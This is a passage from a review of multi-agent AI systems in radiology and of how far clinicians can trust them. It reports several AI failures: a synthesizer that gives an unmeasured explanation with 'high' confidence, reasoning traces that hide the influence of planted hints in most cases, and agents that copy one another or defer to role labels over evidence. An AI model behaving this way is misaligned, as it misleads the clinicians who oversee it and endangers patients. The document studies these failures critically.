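Researchers at Oracle Health AI and Lehigh University describe one such system in *RadAgents* (2026). Its seven agents are each built on a vision–language model. The orchestrator sends a question to one or more of five review agents, which cover the airway, the lungs, the heart and large vessels, the diaphragm, and everything else, such as bones and medical devices. A shared memory, rather than a record-reading agent, holds the patient's details and the results so far. The last agent, the synthesizer, checks the results for conflicts and writes the answer.

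The review agents use tools as well as examining the image themselves. To measure heart size, one tool outlines the heart and lungs, and a short program divides the heart's greatest width by the width of the chest at the same level. On a standard frontal X-ray, a ratio above 0.5 means the heart is enlarged.

RadAgents keeps an execution trace, a record of the steps, messages and tool outputs behind each answer. One published trace shows how it answered the question of whether a patient's trachea (windpipe) was in the midline:

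1. The orchestrator sends the question to the airway agent.
2. The airway agent runs a tool that outlines the trachea correctly but wrongly classifies it as midline.
3. The synthesizer puts the question to a separate vision–language model, which answers that the trachea deviates to the right.
4. Because the two answers conflict, the synthesizer retrieves three similar X-rays from other patients. Two show a deviation to the right and one shows a midline trachea.
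5. The synthesizer answers, correctly and with "high" confidence, that the trachea deviates to the right.

### What hospitals use and what is still research

Bluethgen, Van Veen and colleagues wrote in *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (2025) that AI agents had not entered radiology practice. By late 2026, companies were marketing them. Imaging Technology News' *Jacobian Announces Update to Agentic AI Platform* (2026) describes a commercial platform that coordinates applications and agents to draft reports. At the RSNA meeting that began in November, United Imaging Intelligence (2026) gave the North American debut of a system that coordinates dozens of specialised agents.

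Other products are further from diagnosis or from approval. *Siemens Healthineers Introduces Teamplay AI Assistant* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes an agent that helps hospitals manage their scanners but doesn't read scans. Sectra (2026) planned to demonstrate autonomous reading of chest X-rays at the same meeting, but was still planning to seek FDA clearance for some of its applications.

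*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 300 studies and found no fully autonomous medical agent. Commercial work concentrated on documentation and triage, where the benefits are immediate and the liability is limited. SimonMed, for example, uses triage software for fractures at more than 200 centres, and the mean time to report X-rays with a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours after its introduction. But the company's report-drafting model is still investigational. RadAgents is also a research system, and its developers have so far tested it on existing datasets, not in a clinic.

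### The argument from compound opacity

Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Systems*, argue that opaque agents are harder to understand when they work together than when they work separately, a problem they call compound opacity. To understand a recommendation, a radiologist would have to know how each agent reached its result, what it passed on, how the next agent interpreted that, and how the system combined conflicting results. If the agents exchange several rounds of messages, each may also have changed the others' answers.

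To calibrate their trust, radiologists need some way to tell reliable output from unreliable output. With a single model, a score or a heatmap may offer a clue about the finding in question. Salehi and colleagues think interaction between agents removes such clues, leaving the radiologist to accept the whole recommendation blindly or reject all of it.

Salehi and colleagues give the example of two agents that are each "80% interpretable", and say that the two together must be less interpretable than that. The percentages are only illustrative, since interpretability has no agreed unit. They also acknowledge that their analysis is largely conceptual and that direct evidence about multi-agent systems in radiology is scarce.

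### A lung cancer case, agent by agent

Their most detailed example is an imaginary patient with newly diagnosed lung cancer. Five agents work out how far the cancer has spread and recommend treatment. One reads positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which show where tissue is taking up a radioactive form of sugar, as many cancers do.

| Agent | What it reports | What the radiologist can't see |
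|---|---|---|
| CT | A 3.2 cm tumour, three suspicious lymph nodes and a possible nodule on the lining of the lung | How likely the nodule is to be cancer |
| PET | A suspicious spot in a vertebra, and little uptake in one of the three lymph nodes | How the software adjusted the uptake values |
| Clinical record | A raised tumour marker, lung function, smoking history and general fitness | How much weight the agent gave to fitness |
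| Staging | Stage IVA, with one metastasis outside the chest | How the agent settled the conflict over the third lymph node |
| Treatment | Drugs instead of surgery, and an MRI of the brain | Which factor ruled out surgery |

Uncertainty can disappear when the staging agent turns these findings into a stage. The only finding that could be the metastasis outside the chest is the spot in the vertebra. If that spot and the nodule on the lining of the lung are both benign, the cancer is stage III, where surgery is an option for some patients. Suppose the PET agent estimates a 70% chance that the spot is cancer, and the CT agent estimates a 40% chance that the nodule is. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is cancer is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. A doctor who knew this would probably want a biopsy before ruling out surgery, but the treatment agent can't recover the 18% from the label "stage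 IVA".

The staging agent also settles a conflict without showing it to the radiologist. The CT agent called three lymph nodes suspicious, but only two were active on PET. The conflict doesn't matter in this patient, because a single metastasis outside the chest makes the cancer stage IVA whatever the lymph nodes show, but the doubt about the vertebra matters a great deal. A radiologist who sees only the final stage can't tell which of the hidden decisions were harmless.

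A heatmap could show that the PET agent had responded to the vertebra, which the radiologist could then examine more closely. The heatmap couldn't show why the system recommended drugs over surgery, because the treatment agent worked from a stage and a summary of the patient's record, not an image. The reason might be the metastasis or the patient's poor fitness, and the radiologist would check those in different ways.

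Details can also disappear without any agent making an obvious mistake. Bluethgen and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who reports a "12 mm part-solid ground-glass nodule", which calls for another CT in three to six months. One agent shortens this to a "ground-glass nodule", which calls for one in six to twelve months. The next agent writes "pulmonary opacity", which leads to no clear recommendation.

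Both examples are invented, so they show how information could get lost but not how often it does. *CXRAgent* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. In this system, a director model calls on specialised chest X-ray models, checks their statements against the image, and can then assemble a team of agents with roles such as cardiologist. In one case, a tool reported small collections of fluid around both lungs, and the check rated this as plausible but "less definitive". The cardiologist agent then stated it as a fact. According to the published algorithm, such an agent receives the image and its task, so it may never have received the result of the check. The final report restored some of the doubt but was still wrong. The reference report mentioned possible fluid only on the left, along with a cloudy area there that CXRAgent missed.

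### How errors build up

Salehi and colleagues also argue that errors accumulate. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only 0.95^5 = 77% of the time. This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, that any error spoils the result, and that nothing corrects an error once an agent has made it. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

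| Five agents in sequence, each 95% accurate | Chain is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no checker | 77% |
| Independent errors, checker corrects 60% of them at each step | 90% |
| The same checker, but it also spoils 1% of correct results | 86% |
| Independent errors, checker corrects 10% of them at each step | 79% |
| All five agents fail on the same cases, no checker | 95% |
| No two agents ever fail on the same case, no checker | 75% |

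If each step in a five-step chain has a 5% error rate, a checker that corrects 60% of errors cuts that rate to 2%. All five steps are then correct about 90% of the time (0.98^5), assuming errors are independent. But if the checker also turned more than about 3% of correct results into errors, the chain would do better without it.

CXRAgent's results suggest that 60% is optimistic. On a chest X-ray benchmark, Lou and colleagues found that checking the tools' statements raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.4% with one director model and from 60.5% to 64.3% with another, so the check removed a net 6% and 10% of the errors. In a harder test, the system received one correct statement and three misleading ones about each image, and the check added only 1.9 to 5.7 percentage points. A checker might do better on simpler tasks that agents get right 95% of the time. But CXRAgent's checker is the director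 model itself, so it may make the same mistakes as the director. Salehi and colleagues recommend checkers with different algorithms or training data.

Correlated errors can therefore help or harm. A checker catches fewer mistakes if it tends to make the same ones as the agent it checks. But if the five agents tend to make their mistakes on the same cases, such as blurred scans, fewer cases go wrong in total. Without a checker, the chain's accuracy must lie between 75% and 95%, so 77% is close to the worst case.

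Many systems are not simple chains, either. RadAgents' five review agents work in parallel, and the question about the trachea needed only one of them. If all five contributed to a report and each was right 95% of the time, the report would have a 77% chance of containing no errors, but each part would still be right 95% of the time.

*RadAgents* compares a multi-agent system with the same underlying model working alone with tools and the same written procedures. On 2,500 questions about chest X-rays, it reports an accuracy of 73.6% for the full system and 63.5% for the single model. Without the step that retrieves similar X-rays, the multi-agent system scored 66.9%, so dividing the work added 3.4 percentage points and retrieval added 6.7. On another benchmark, dividing the work added only half a point. These gains are small, but the 77% figure might have led one to expect a steep loss.

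### Whether recorded steps make a system easier to audit

Developers of these systems argue that splitting a task into recorded steps makes the process more transparent. A single large model may return a report without showing how it was produced, whereas RadAgents shows the outlines and measurements it used. If it reports an enlarged heart, a radiologist can check the outline and remeasure the ratio.

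The trace of the trachea question shows which tool made the mistake and what evidence overruled it. It also shows that the synthesizer attributed the mistake to the patient being rotated, although no step measured rotation. Rotation would also have been a reason to doubt the final answer, because it can make a central trachea look displaced. A radiologist who saw only the correct answer and its "high" confidence would not have known any of this.

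Salehi and colleagues accept part of this reply. They recommend that agents exchange messages in ordinary language and that systems log these messages. Their objection still applies to steps that depend on a model's learned judgement. A log can show that the staging agent counted two lymph nodes instead of three without showing why.

A trace can also leave out what really influenced the answer. In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) tested this with a single agent of the same name, which uses ten tools to check and revise a draft report on a chest CT. It is a different system from RadAgents. The researchers added a right or wrong hint to requests about 1,000 scans, such as a remark that the scan seemed to show calcium in the arteries. When RadAgent had been right without a hint, it stayed right despite a wrong hint 83.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat, the model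 that writes its first draft.

When a hint changed RadAgent's answer, the trace or report acknowledged the hint's influence in only 37% of cases. Roschewitz and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit because they used another language model to judge the acknowledgements. CT-Chat, which produces only a report, never acknowledged a hint. The trace is therefore an improvement, but a radiologist reading it would usually have found no sign of the hint's influence. Because RadAgent is a single agent with tools, the experiment is evidence for recording the steps, but not for dividing them among several agents.

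Reading a trace also takes time. In another of Salehi and colleagues' imaginary cases, seven agents handle an emergency scan for a stroke. Two give inconsistent estimates of how much of the brain is damaged, and a third combines the estimates into a recommendation about removing the clot. The radiologist could perhaps work out afterwards how the system had resolved the inconsistency, but not while the patient was waiting for treatment.

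### Testing the whole system

A hospital could measure the staging system's reliability without inspecting each step, by running it on several hundred past patients already staged by specialists and counting how often its results matched theirs. A good record could justify relying on it, as with drugs and single AI models. Salehi and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that opacity makes it impossible for radiologists to judge when recommendations are dependable. They also call for studies of how well radiologists' trust matches the performance of such systems, which would test the claim directly.

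In one test of this kind, by Lou and colleagues, five radiologists compared pairs of reports on 100 chest X-rays without knowing which system had written them or needing to read a trace. They judged CXRAgent's report more accurate in 67.2% of comparisons on average, but when the other report was LLaVA-Rad's, they chose CXRAgent's in only 50.8% and LLaVA-Rad's in 42.8%. LLaVA-Rad is a single model that CXRAgent uses as a tool, so the additional agents may have added little to what it could do alone.

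Such tests are harder to interpret for a multi-agent system because it can take different routes to an answer. RadAgents has written procedures for common tasks and improvises when none fits. It improvised on 2.1% of cases when writing reports but on 18.1% of questions in one benchmark. Suppose a system improvises on 18% of cases, and is right 60% of the time when it does and 90% of the time when it follows a procedure. Its overall accuracy is about 85%, which is 5 points too low for the cases where it follows a procedure and 25 points too high for those where it improvises. The trace shows which route the system took, so a hospital could measure the accuracy of each route and show radiologists the figure that applies.

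Conflicts between tools could serve as a similar warning, one that radiologists could use without understanding how the agents work. In a test of 100 cases, RadAgents' tools disagreed in 38. The standard synthesizer resolved 17 of these conflicts, and a version with a larger model resolved 23. An answer that follows a conflict therefore deserves less weight than usual, even when the synthesizer's reported confidence is high, as it was about the trachea.

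A hospital would also have to repeat its tests whenever someone changed one of the agents. Zhu and colleagues describe new technical standards that let a hospital replace one agent without rebuilding its connections to the others. But a better agent doesn't guarantee a better system. Bluethgen and colleagues cite work by Bedi and others in which optimising the agents individually made the whole system perform worse, because information flowed less well between them.

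## What agreement and visible reasoning among AI agents are worth

Compound opacity makes it hard to follow how several agents reached a result, so a radiologist may look for simpler signs that the result is sound, such as agreement among the agents or visible reasoning. Agreement is strong evidence if the agents checked the scan separately but weak if they copied one another, and the final report may look the same in both cases.

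### Three readings or one reading three times

Suppose three agents examine a scan for a disease, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. A positive report from one agent has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. If the agents' errors are independent, the ratios multiply, and three positive reports have a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If the second and third agents only repeat the first, the ratio stays at 9. The radiologist sees three positive reports in both cases, but at a prevalence of 10%, the disease is 99% likely if the errors are independent and 50% likely if the other agents only repeat the first.

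Even occasional copying removes most of the value of agreement. The table assumes that the second and third agents copy the first in a random share of cases and read the scan independently in the rest.

| Share of cases with copying | Likelihood ratio of three positive reports | Chance of disease at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 729 | 99% |
| 1% | 367 | 98% |
| 10% | 68 | 88% |
| 50% | 16 | 64% |
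| 100% | 9 | 50% |

The ratio falls so quickly because three independent agents would all wrongly report disease in only 1 of every 1,000 healthy patients. Copying in 10% of cases raises that to about 11 in 1,000.

How often AI agents disagree can help show whether their errors are independent. Three agents that are each 90% accurate and err independently would disagree in 27% of cases. If a system's agents disagree much less often than their individual accuracy predicts, their errors are probably not independent. A hospital could check this on past scans with known diagnoses if the system records each agent's answer.

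People don't seem to make this allowance unprompted. *The Illusion of Consensus* reports four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the sources relied on one primary source as when the sources were independent. This was true even right after they said that independent sources were more believable. Radiologists who see three agents agree may therefore need to know where the agreement came from, and a general warning about copying may not be enough.

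### Shared errors without any copying

AI agents can make the same mistakes without communicating. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they were accurate or shared characteristics. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing agents from different vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

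Forecasting provides a way to put a number on the loss. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three vendors' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. When someone averages *n* equally accurate estimates whose errors have a correlation of *r*, the average is as precise as this many independent estimates:

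effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the three models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2 independent opinions. For three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2, it would give 2.1.

Voting can discard a right answer that one of the models found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

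These results concern text questions outside medicine, and errors in reading images may overlap more or less than errors on those questions. The head CT study by Fang and colleagues, in which five models checked bleed-detection software, allows a direct estimate of what agreement is worth in radiology. The software flagged 783 of 1,315 scans with bleeding and 60 of 1,604 without it, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 16. All five models agreed with 632 of the correct flags and 21 of the false ones, so a flag with unanimous support had a ratio of about 37.

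Agreement from five more models therefore roughly doubled the weight of a flag. Five independent agents like those in the first example would have multiplied it by 9^5, or about 59,000. Agreement also made a clear result more reassuring, lowering its likelihood ratio from 0.42 to 0.17. These gains are useful, but a radiologist who treated the five models as colleagues giving separate opinions would greatly overestimate them.

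### When every model reads the same evidence

Many agent systems look up medical knowledge before answering, and several agents may receive the same document. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested how this affects agreement. They gave 34 language models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, first with no help and then with a report on the question and its answer options. A separate system had written each report from articles on Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. All 34 models received the same report for each question, but none saw another's answer.

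| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Median share of models choosing the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |
| Questions on which the most popular answer was right | 153 | 149 |
| Questions on which it was wrong | 16 | 20 |

With shared evidence, the AI agents agreed more on the right answer for 95 questions and more on a wrong answer for 11. Their agreement fell on 30 questions and stayed the same on 33.

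The average model's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, but the number of questions on which the most popular answer was wrong also rose, from 16 to 20. Although that increase is small enough to be chance, there is no sign that the extra agreement made the vote more accurate. Much of the improvement came from weak models. Gemma-3-4B, for example, rose from 51% to 71%, while many of the stronger models changed little. Correcting a few more models doesn't change the vote when most are already right, but a misleading report can turn a right majority into a wrong one. On one question, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points.

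Strong agreement still tended to indicate a correct answer. With the report, the median share of models choosing the most popular answer was 97% when that answer was right and 59% when it was wrong. But on three questions, at least 80% of the models agreed and fewer than 40% were right, up from one question without the report. A radiologist could reasonably trust a near-unanimous answer more than a divided one, as long as they remembered that a single bad document can also produce unanimity.

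The questions contained no images, so the models could not misread a scan. Farajiamiri and colleagues suggest giving agents evidence from different sources, or warning them when the evidence is weak or conflicting, but tested neither.

### What agents do when they discuss a case

Discussion gives agents a chance to correct one another, but also a chance to copy. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined which of these happens with a method they call MedAgentAudit. They audited six existing systems:

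- ColaCare and MedAgents have doctor agents analyse a case, a further agent summarise their views, and the doctors review the summary.
- MAC runs an open debate until a supervisor finds a consensus.
- MDAgents recruits larger teams for harder questions.
- HealthcareAgent has safety supervisors review one preliminary analysis.
- ReConcile lets agents revise their answers after reading the others', then counts votes weighted by confidence.

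The questions came from three text datasets (MedQA, PubMedQA and MedXpertQA) and three image datasets (PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE). VQA-RAD and SLAKE contain radiology images. The researchers took 100 questions from each dataset and ran all six systems on them with each of four language models. That makes 14,400 cases, although there were only 600 different questions.

The researchers collected 3,600 records of agents' discussions to decide what to look for. A language model suggested labels for the failures in 720 of these, and two clinical experts merged the labels into ten types. Two experts then labelled another 360 records and found no failures outside the ten types. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, audited the agents' messages at set points without interfering.

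| Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|
| An agent reports something that isn't in the image or text | 16.63% |
| An agent ignores or misuses the image or other required input | 4.59% |
| The system assigns specialists who don't suit the question | 22.71% |
| An agent gives generic reasoning instead of its specialty's | 42.73% |
| Agents repeat initial views without adding or checking evidence | 98.42% |
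| Agents leave contradictory claims unresolved | 9.33% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| The final decision follows an agent's role or style, not the evidence | 28.76% |
| The final decision ignores contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.48% |
| The system changes its view between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% |

Some failure rates cover only the systems or cases where the failure was possible. For instance, the rate for choosing unsuitable specialists covers only systems that choose their own specialists.

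The figure of 98.42% makes repetition seem more frequent than it was, because a case counted if repetition occurred even once in the discussion. Even so, the auditor found repetition in 87% of individual checks. Repeating a correct answer doesn't harm the patient, but it adds no evidence. When a second agent restates the first agent's view, the group's likelihood ratio falls from 729 towards 9. The agents' first answers, before any discussion, would be a better guide to how much separate support a finding has.

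In one case, an agent looking at a pathology image chose the right answer but described a specimen label as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the group unanimously agreed on a wrong answer. A radiologist who saw only the vote would have had no reason to doubt it, but comparing the first description with the image would have exposed the error.

Authority bias, in which the final decision follows an agent's role or style, was more common on the radiology questions, at 47.55% for VQA-RAD and 41.25% for SLAKE. In one case about a pelvic CT, two specialist agents kept one answer, but the summarising agent switched to another because the agent labelled "Radiology" preferred it. The same language model played every role in these systems, so the label "Radiology" changed the agent's instructions but gave it no extra training. Such deference might make sense among people,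 since a radiologist has years of training that a surgeon lacks.

Authority bias appeared in 35.30% of checks when agents' views were first combined and in 68.75% by the third round. Several of the systems stop when the agents agree, so the cases that reach a third round are probably harder, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that longer discussion causes more deference.

The 5.11% rate for overriding a correct minority understates the risk that a lone agent with the right answer will be overruled, because the percentage includes all the cases where no minority was right. In one VQA-RAD case, an agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but the system kept the majority's view that they were normal.

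Agreement on an answer can also hide conflicting reasons. Three specialist agents chose the same option on a cancer question but used incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The summarising agent treated the conflict as a difference in terminology.

#### How far to trust the audit

To check the auditor, the researchers sampled 20 flagged and 20 unflagged instances for each of the ten failures. Three clinical experts judged each instance. They confirmed 152 of the 200 flags and found failures in six of the 200 unflagged instances. The auditor's average F1 score, which combines the share of failures it found with the share of its flags that were right, was 0.845. The rates for individual failures are therefore approximate, especially for those that take clinical judgement to recognise. Gemini 3 Flash also powered the agents in a quarter of the audited cases and may have missed some of the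 same errors they did, although the clinicians' checks offer some protection.

The same study's accuracy figures support the finding that discussion added little independent evidence. On the two radiology datasets, single models averaged 79.8% and teams 80.6%. The teams did better in 26 of 48 comparisons, worse in 18 and equally well in four. On yes-or-no questions, three independent agents with 80% accuracy would reach about 90% by majority vote. Not all the audited systems use a vote, but their average accuracy was well below that.

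The audit used benchmark questions with fixed answers, so the agents did not have to do clinical work such as searching a full CT for unexpected findings, comparing it with earlier scans or writing a report. It also did not cover systems that use specialised tools, such as RadAgents, where a measurement can bring new evidence into a discussion. One model played all the agents in each run, so the results may understate how well teams of different models would do. The study is strong evidence that agents can appear to consult one another without checking anything, but how often this happens could be quite different in a hospital.

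### Reasoning that physicians can see

A visible trace might let a radiologist tell real checks from repetition. The best evidence on how physicians respond to one comes from a study of a single model that uses tools, not a team of agents. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians evaluated answers to 315 cases that combined text and images, most of them from medical exams and similar sources. They compared answers from OpenAI's o3 using tools such as web search and image analysis, the same model without tools, and the older GPT-4o.

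The physicians first judged the reasoning of the two versions of o3 without knowing which was which. They preferred the tool-using version's reasoning in 265 of 315 cases (84.1%), in 119 of them mainly because it cited guidelines or other literature. In one example, the patient was a woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. The tool-using model first considered adenosine, then looked up its safety in asthma and recommended verapamil, which was the reference answer. A physician could check that guideline without knowing how the model worked.

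But the tool-using model was right in only 110 of 315 cases (34.9%). Even if the physicians preferred its reasoning in all 110, they also preferred it in at least 155 cases where its answer was wrong. More than half of the reasoning they preferred therefore led to a wrong answer. They were comparing it with another model's reasoning, so they may have preferred it without thinking it was good.

The physicians then ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The published figures imply these counts for the tool-using model:

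| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 105 | 49 |
| Ranked second or third | 5 | 156 |
| Total | 110 | 205 |

Yan and colleagues use the term over-reliance for cases where physicians ranked a wrong answer first, which happened with 49 of the 205 wrong answers (23.9%). A physician deciding whether to act on a top-ranked answer needs to know what share of top-ranked answers were wrong, which was 49 of 154, or 32%.

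Ranking is a poor measure of reliance. The physicians had to put one answer first even if they would have followed none, which inflates the measure of over-reliance. Ranking at random would put a wrong answer first a third of the time. But the measure also misses cases where a physician might have followed a wrong answer ranked second. The study also didn't record the physicians' diagnoses before they saw the models' answers, so it can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind.

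Forced ranking also distorts the comparison with the version without tools. Physicians ranked 67 of that version's 245 wrong answers first (27.4%), and the difference from the tool-using version's 23.9% could easily be chance. They did not rank 37 of its 70 right answers first (52.9%), compared with 5 of 110 (4.5%) for the tool-using version. Yan and colleagues count this as aversion to AI, but when two models are both right, only one can be ranked first. The difference in how often right answers were not ranked first accounts for most of the tool-using version's apparent advantage in calibration.

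The physicians favoured right answers much more often than wrong ones, so they were not simply impressed by a long trace. But the tool-using version was also more accurate than the version without tools (35% against 22%), and the study doesn't separate the effect of seeing the tool use from the effect of better answers. A fairer test would show physicians identical answers with and without the trace. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty to all these counts.

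Physicians rejected the tool-using model's reasoning in 50 cases. In 21 of them, the model reasoned in circles or searched repeatedly without progress, and in 15 it misapplied the evidence it had found. A reader can spot these problems in a reasoning trace, but errors are harder to notice when the trace is fluent. Length did not indicate accuracy in Farajiamiri and colleagues' study, where the median response with the shared report was 660 tokens (words or parts of words) when right and 668 when wrong. Written reasoning also may not show what produced an answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) notes this limitation from earlier research on language models and examines it in models that read medical images.

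A trace is therefore most useful where it points to something outside the model's own account that the radiologist can check directly, such as a guideline, a measurement or a place on the scan. A statement that the agents "considered" another diagnosis is less useful because the radiologist can't verify it.

### Interfaces that show disagreement

Some designers try to highlight the important disagreements so that clinicians don't have to read a whole trace. *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MDTRoom, an interface for teams of agents that discuss rare diseases. An MDT, or multidisciplinary team, is a group of hospital specialists who meet to discuss a patient. The interface keeps the patient's data on screen and marks which agents used each item and for which diagnosis. A panel lists the conflicts between agents, and a timeline shows when each agent changed its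 opinion. The clinician can send a correction to one agent without restarting the discussion.

Kuai and colleagues tested MDTRoom with 12 people from clinical backgrounds, whose average age was 27. Each participant worked on one case with MDTRoom and another with a plain transcript from the same kind of agent team. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their ability to identify conflicts at 5.58 with MDTRoom and 3.25 with the transcript, and their ability to follow changes of opinion at 6.17 and 3.75. They rated mental demand lower with MDTRoom (3.83, compared with 5.42 for the transcript), and all 12 preferred MDTRoom.

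Several participants said the marked conflicts showed them where to apply their own knowledge. Nine said they started with the patient's data and then consulted the agents' interpretations, instead of reading the agents' reasoning first and trying to trace it back. That habit might protect them from an early mistake that every later agent repeats.

However, the results are ratings and interviews, which don't measure whether participants reached the right diagnosis or rejected wrong advice. Participants' confidence in their diagnosis was about the same with both interfaces (5.67 and 5.42), which could be good or bad depending on how often they were right. MDTRoom also handles only text and structured data, such as imaging reports, and not the images themselves. Its "Resolved" label could mislead, because the audit found that agents often defer to a role or a majority. A conflict that ended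 that way would look settled even though nobody had checked the evidence.

Another approach is to have one agent give its answer before it sees the others' answer. In *FRAC-MAS* (Iyer, Bhathawala and colleagues, 2026), which classifies fractures on X-rays, that agent is a critic that checks the joint diagnosis of four image models. The system refers the case to a clinician if the critic rejects the models' diagnosis or confidently prefers another, or if the models' prediction set contains more than one diagnosis.

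On 112 test images, the image models were right 91.1% of the time. The system referred 15 images to a clinician, and the diagnosis was right on 93.8% of the rest. The image models therefore made ten errors, of which the system referred four and missed six. The models had classified the other 11 referred images correctly. That may be a reasonable amount of extra work to catch four errors, but the numbers are very small. The critic's contribution is also unclear, because the prediction sets contained an average of 1.08 diagnoses, so the image models' own uncertainty could account for more than half of the referrals.

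Asking the critic first stops it from copying another agent's answer, but both can still misread the same faint fracture line. Three orthopaedic clinicians also diagnosed X-rays themselves before reviewing the system's output, and rated its technical accuracy 4.14 out of 5 on average. As with MDTRoom, a favourable rating doesn't show how clinicians would use the system's advice.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues recommend that systems display the agents' votes, reasons for dissent and changes of opinion, but their audit did not test such a display on clinicians. A direct test would show radiologists the same unanimous answers, some right and some wrong, with and without a record of which agents had examined the scan before seeing another agent's answer. If the record helped, radiologists would follow fewer of the wrong answers that came from copying while still accepting the right ones.

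## Reading order, division of cases and legal liability

A hospital can change how much its radiologists rely on AI without changing the software, by deciding when they see its output and which scans they read. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three common arrangements. In concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the AI's result while reading the scan. In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the scan without the AI's result, then reviews it with the result. In first-reader use, the AI picks out suspicious areas and the radiologist assesses those. A hospital can also show the result only when it contradicts the radiologist's reading, or divide the scans so that the AI decides some and radiologists decide the rest.

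### AI shown from the start

The main risk of concurrent reading is anchoring, in which a person's opinion shifts towards the first one they see. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight gave a provisional answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's output.

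| | AI from the start | AI after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that readers also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which readers found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The software flagged any finding it scored at 60% or more. Readers who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just under 60% and 48% of those that scored just over. Readers who gave their own answer before seeing the AI reported 25% and 40%. Findings just above and just below the cutoff had almost the same scores, so much of the difference must have come from the flag itself. The effect was concentrated in findings that didn't need urgent care.

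If the figures in the table are right, showing the AI's result first raises accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 4 when the AI is wrong, so it improves accuracy on balance if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right 94% of the time overall. But with so few readers, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a working hospital system as they read 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heatmap. Radiologists rejected 30% of these alerts in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. When the software found no clot, they disagreed with it only 2 to 3% of the time throughout.

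The falling rejection rate could mean that radiologists had learned the software was usually right, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. The records don't show which, because they lack an independent diagnosis for most patients. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, so at least some of them were probably trusting the software too much or too little.

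Concurrent AI has an inconsistent effect on time. In the lung clot study, the average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16%, but this time includes waiting as well as reading. Readers in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study were faster with AI, while the two readers in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* were slower. The senior reader's median time rose from 89 to 103 seconds and the junior's from 107 to 122.

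### AI shown after an independent reading

Asking radiologists for an answer before they see the AI's output keeps the AI from influencing that answer, but can also make them less likely to correct their mistakes. The eight readers in Fogliato and colleagues' second group, who answered first, changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments after seeing the AI's output. They revised about 5% of the answers that conflicted with its flags, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They also felt more slowed down by the AI than the other group did, although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

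Radiologists may be unwilling to let software change their minds, which would keep it from correcting them. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 33 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

Reviews of lung nodule detection show that second-reader AI can nevertheless help. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, combined seven studies and found that readers detected about 39% more nodules with AI than without it. Sensitivity rose in both arrangements:

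| | Without AI | With AI | Average change in time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader (five studies) | 21–73% | 38–86% | 78 seconds longer |
| Concurrent (three studies) | 64–72% | 80–84% | 11 seconds shorter |

Neither change in time was statistically significant, and the confidence interval for concurrent reading ran from about eight minutes shorter to eight minutes longer. The studies also used different scans, readers and software, and some of the software was of the older kind, so the table can't show which order is better. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms found more of them with AI.

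### AI shown only on disagreement

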